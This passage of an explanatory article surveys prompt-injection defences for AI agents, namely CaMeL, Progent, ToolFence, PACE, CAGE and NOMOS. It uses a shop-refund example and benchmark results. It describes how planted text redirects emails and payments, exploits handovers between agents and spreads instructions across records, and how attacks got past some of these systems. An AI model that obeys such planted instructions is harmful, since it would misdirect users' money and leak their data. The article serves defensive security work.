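| `get_order`, `get_complaint` | none | – | runs |
| `issue_refund` | order number and amount come from the employee or the shop's database | number from the employee, €18.50 from the database | runs |
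| `send_email` | the recipient may read everything in the message | address from the complaint, order readable only by the shop and its customer | blocked |

The system could ask the employee to approve the email instead of blocking it, but this would have the same weaknesses as other approval prompts. The same policy would also block a legitimate email if the real customer had written from a second address.

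A CaMeL policy checks one call at a time, so it can't easily require a later action, such as a confirmation email after every refund. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and can repair the plan.

### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Later tests on AgentDojo by Li, Cao and Xiao, and by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *PACE*, found a considerable loss in performance. Both groups were comparing their own systems with CaMeL.

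| Tested by | Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Utility, undefended | Utility, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Li, Cao and Xiao | Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 37.1% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 0.3% | 62.6% | 35.1% |
| Li, Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.8% | 28.1% | 75.7% | 60.0% |
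| Li, Wang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 36.1% | 73.8% | 57.0% |

The first two rows average over six styles of attack, and the other rows give the worst of three. CaMeL lowered utility by 16 to 27 points in every case. It also took 81.7 seconds per task with Qwen3-max, compared with 6.3 seconds for the undefended agent.

The attack rates of 28% and 36% are hard to believe, because the other tests found rates near zero and it is unclear how planted text could succeed that often if it can't alter the program. The undefended rates of almost 100% are also far above what other researchers report for recent models, so something in this set-up may make attacks unusually easy. The paper also appears to contain at least one copying error. On another benchmark, five of CaMeL's six figures for the Qwen model are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for an unrelated defence.

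*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL reduces task success less for stronger models. On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, it lowered success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because the program could no longer be changed when a tool result showed that the task needed another step.

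They also split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and attacked each model 949 times. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the reduction came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so this test can't show any benefit for that model, though a test with adaptive attacks might.

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. Suppose one of the shop's agents reads complaints and asks another to send emails. If the first agent copies text from a complaint into its request, the second treats that text as a trusted instruction and plans accordingly. The system is then insecure even though each agent follows CaMeL's design. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, after which no attack succeeded.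 The fix lowered utility on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points.

CaMeL's code may also fall short of its design's guarantee, because the interpreter can lose track of a dependency. Suppose a program sets a refund at €60.50 and lowers it to €18.50 only if the complaint mentions just the mug. An attacker who leaves the mug out of the complaint gets the larger amount, and the interpreter may still label that amount as trusted even though it depends on the complaint. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this flaw.

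### Checking calls without fixing the plan

In several newer systems, the agent chooses its next call as usual, and software outside the model checks the call before it runs. This avoids much of CaMeL's loss of utility.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks any tool call that isn't allowed by a set of rules about tool names and arguments. For the employee's request, one rule might allow `issue_refund` only for order A-1042 and at most €18.50. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and may propose changes as results come in. A solver (a program that decides logical questions) then checks whether the proposed rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect automatically.

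This prevents a hijacked model from quietly giving the agent more access. It doesn't help if the initial rules were too loose, for example if they allowed email to any address, including the attacker's.

With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same, even though the researchers approved every request for wider access. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. When a person reviewed the rules and every request for wider access, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of changes needed this review.

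Li, Cao and Xiao built ToolFence to stop attacks in which the agent calls a permitted tool with an argument supplied by the attacker. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and a planted message supplies another account number. The task requires the payment tool, so a list of permitted tools wouldn't block the attack. ToolFence requires each sensitive argument to match a value in the user's request or a particular field returned by a particular tool. It also limits how often the agent can use each permission. If the agent needs a call that the rules don't cover, a separate model decides whether the user's request justifies it.

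Most of the protection against attacks comes from the argument check. On ASB with Llama 3.3 70B, removing it raised attack success from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the model that grants extra permissions barely changed attack success but lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

PACE, by Li, Wang and colleagues, makes two checks before each call. One looks for a recorded path from untrusted or secret data to a dangerous action, and the other compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorized. In a test on 198 AgentDojo cases, either check alone stopped every attack, but the path check alone reduced utility from 76.8% to 13.6%. The version in the main tests can therefore let the authorization check overrule the path check, so PACE's formal guarantee about paths doesn't cover every call it allows.

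The table shows AgentDojo results for all four systems.

| System | Model | Attack success | Utility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 43.1% | 12.95 times as long |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | about the same | 6% of rule changes need approval |
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% | 1.63 times as long |
| PACE | Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 59.7% | not reported |

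Only CaMeL and ToolFence have results on the same test, which ToolFence's developers ran. ToolFence did much worse on other benchmarks. With Qwen3-max, 6.1% of the tool-poisoning attacks in MCPTox still succeeded, as did 29.4% of the long attacks in AgentLAB, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) deals mainly with wrong data, so it has no comparable attack success rate. The paper gives the example of an agent that tries to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The record is labelled as a credit check, which has a limit of 0.60. But the label may be out of date, and the limit for a sanctions check is 0.52. The score may also be off by up to 0.10.

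Checking each error separately would miss the problem, which appears only when both occur. If only the score is wrong, it could be as high as 0.56, still below the 0.60 threshold. If only the label is wrong, the threshold drops to 0.52, but the correct score of 0.46 is still below it. If both are wrong, the score could reach 0.56 and exceed the 0.52 threshold. CAGE therefore checks the combinations, allows an action only if it would be safe in all of them, and otherwise sends the case to a person. In the researchers' tests, this removed the wrong approvals that such errors cause while leaving a useful share of decisions automatic. The guarantee covers only errors of the assumed size, so a completely fabricated record could still get through.

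### Attackers who know the rules

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the defense. Attackers should find it harder to adapt to a rule than to a detector, because rewording the text doesn't change where an account number came from. They would have to find a gap in the rules or mislead a model that writes or extends them.

Li, Wang and colleagues tested this on 30 pairs of a user task and an attack, letting a program revise each attack up to 50 times. The attacks succeeded in 21 pairs against the undefended agent and in none against PACE. With so small a sample, the true success rate against PACE for similar pairs could still be as high as 11%. More importantly, every pair involved an action that the user's request didn't authorize, which is what PACE is designed to block. The adaptive test included none of the 254 AgentDojo pairs (40% of 629) that involve no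 unauthorized action.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to set a security policy for every tool, such as a rule that an order summary may go only to its customer. The CaMeL researchers acknowledge that this burdens users. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

Progent and ToolFence address this by having a model write the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that handwritten rules are error-prone, and that Progent's automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. Progent's solver now addresses part of the second problem, but only if whoever approves the wider rules is careful.

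*NOMOS* (2026) turns policies that an organization has already written in ordinary language into checks on tool calls. With a Gemma model, attack success on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero. On the travel tasks, one attack got through because the generated check was less strict than the policy sentence it came from.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

If an employee asks the agent to deal with today's complaints, the right calls depend on what the complaints contain, so a program fixed in advance has to anticipate every case. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require changes of plan, Li, Wang and colleagues found that CaMeL completed between 0% and 4% of tasks, compared with 63% to 75% for undefended agents. Their other CaMeL results are a reason to treat these figures with caution, but a large loss would be expected on tasks like these.

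Vague requests are also more dangerous when no defence is in place. In AutoDojo's banking tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user fully specified the request.

ToolFence can grant new permissions during a task, but a model must then judge whether a new step is legitimate. Attackers on AgentLAB exploited this by spreading instructions over several records until a harmful action looked like a necessary step. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper that accepts this limitation and recommends building agents that can't solve arbitrary tasks.

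PACE seems to do better, with utility on the full AgentDyn benchmark within 3 points of the undefended agent's. But in a sample of 60 AgentDyn cases, it cut utility from 66.7% to 33.3%.

### When a permitted call does harm

NOMOS's score of zero on banking tasks leaves out some successful interference. Planted instructions still redirected payments to payees the user already knew, which the rules allowed and AgentDojo didn't count as attacks. In nine office tasks, the agent also carried out deletions an attacker had ordered when it ran on a Llama model. In a travel task, it emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which no written rule forbade.

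Stricter rules would prevent some of these cases, but not all. In one banking task, the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. ToolFence allowed the payments because the number came from the user. Shi, He and colleagues also exclude attacks that persuade an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options, and attacks that only change what the agent tells the user.

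A dishonest complaint causes the same problem for the shop. If a customer falsely reports a broken teapot and an employee asks the agent to refund it, every value comes from a trusted source and the refund goes through. The shop would need evidence of the damage, such as a photograph, to prevent this.

### What developers can use today

Products such as Claude Code rely mainly on trained models, sandboxes, and approval by people or a classifier. CaMeL, ToolFence, PACE and CAGE are still research systems, and their results come from benchmarks rather than daily use. Progent is easier to adopt because it sits between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues connected it to two common frameworks, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and the attack success rate fell to around 1%.

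Some open-source software offers simpler permission checks. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime that checks permissions before each call and records its decisions, but the paper doesn't claim any formal guarantee.

The shop can apply CaMeL's main idea without any of these systems, because its refunds always follow the same few steps. A programmer could write the plan once by hand, as a program that fetches the order, has a model without tools pick the broken item from the order's list, refunds the price recorded in the database, and emails the address on file. A planted instruction could still make the model pick the teapot instead of the mug, but it couldn't redirect the money or the email.
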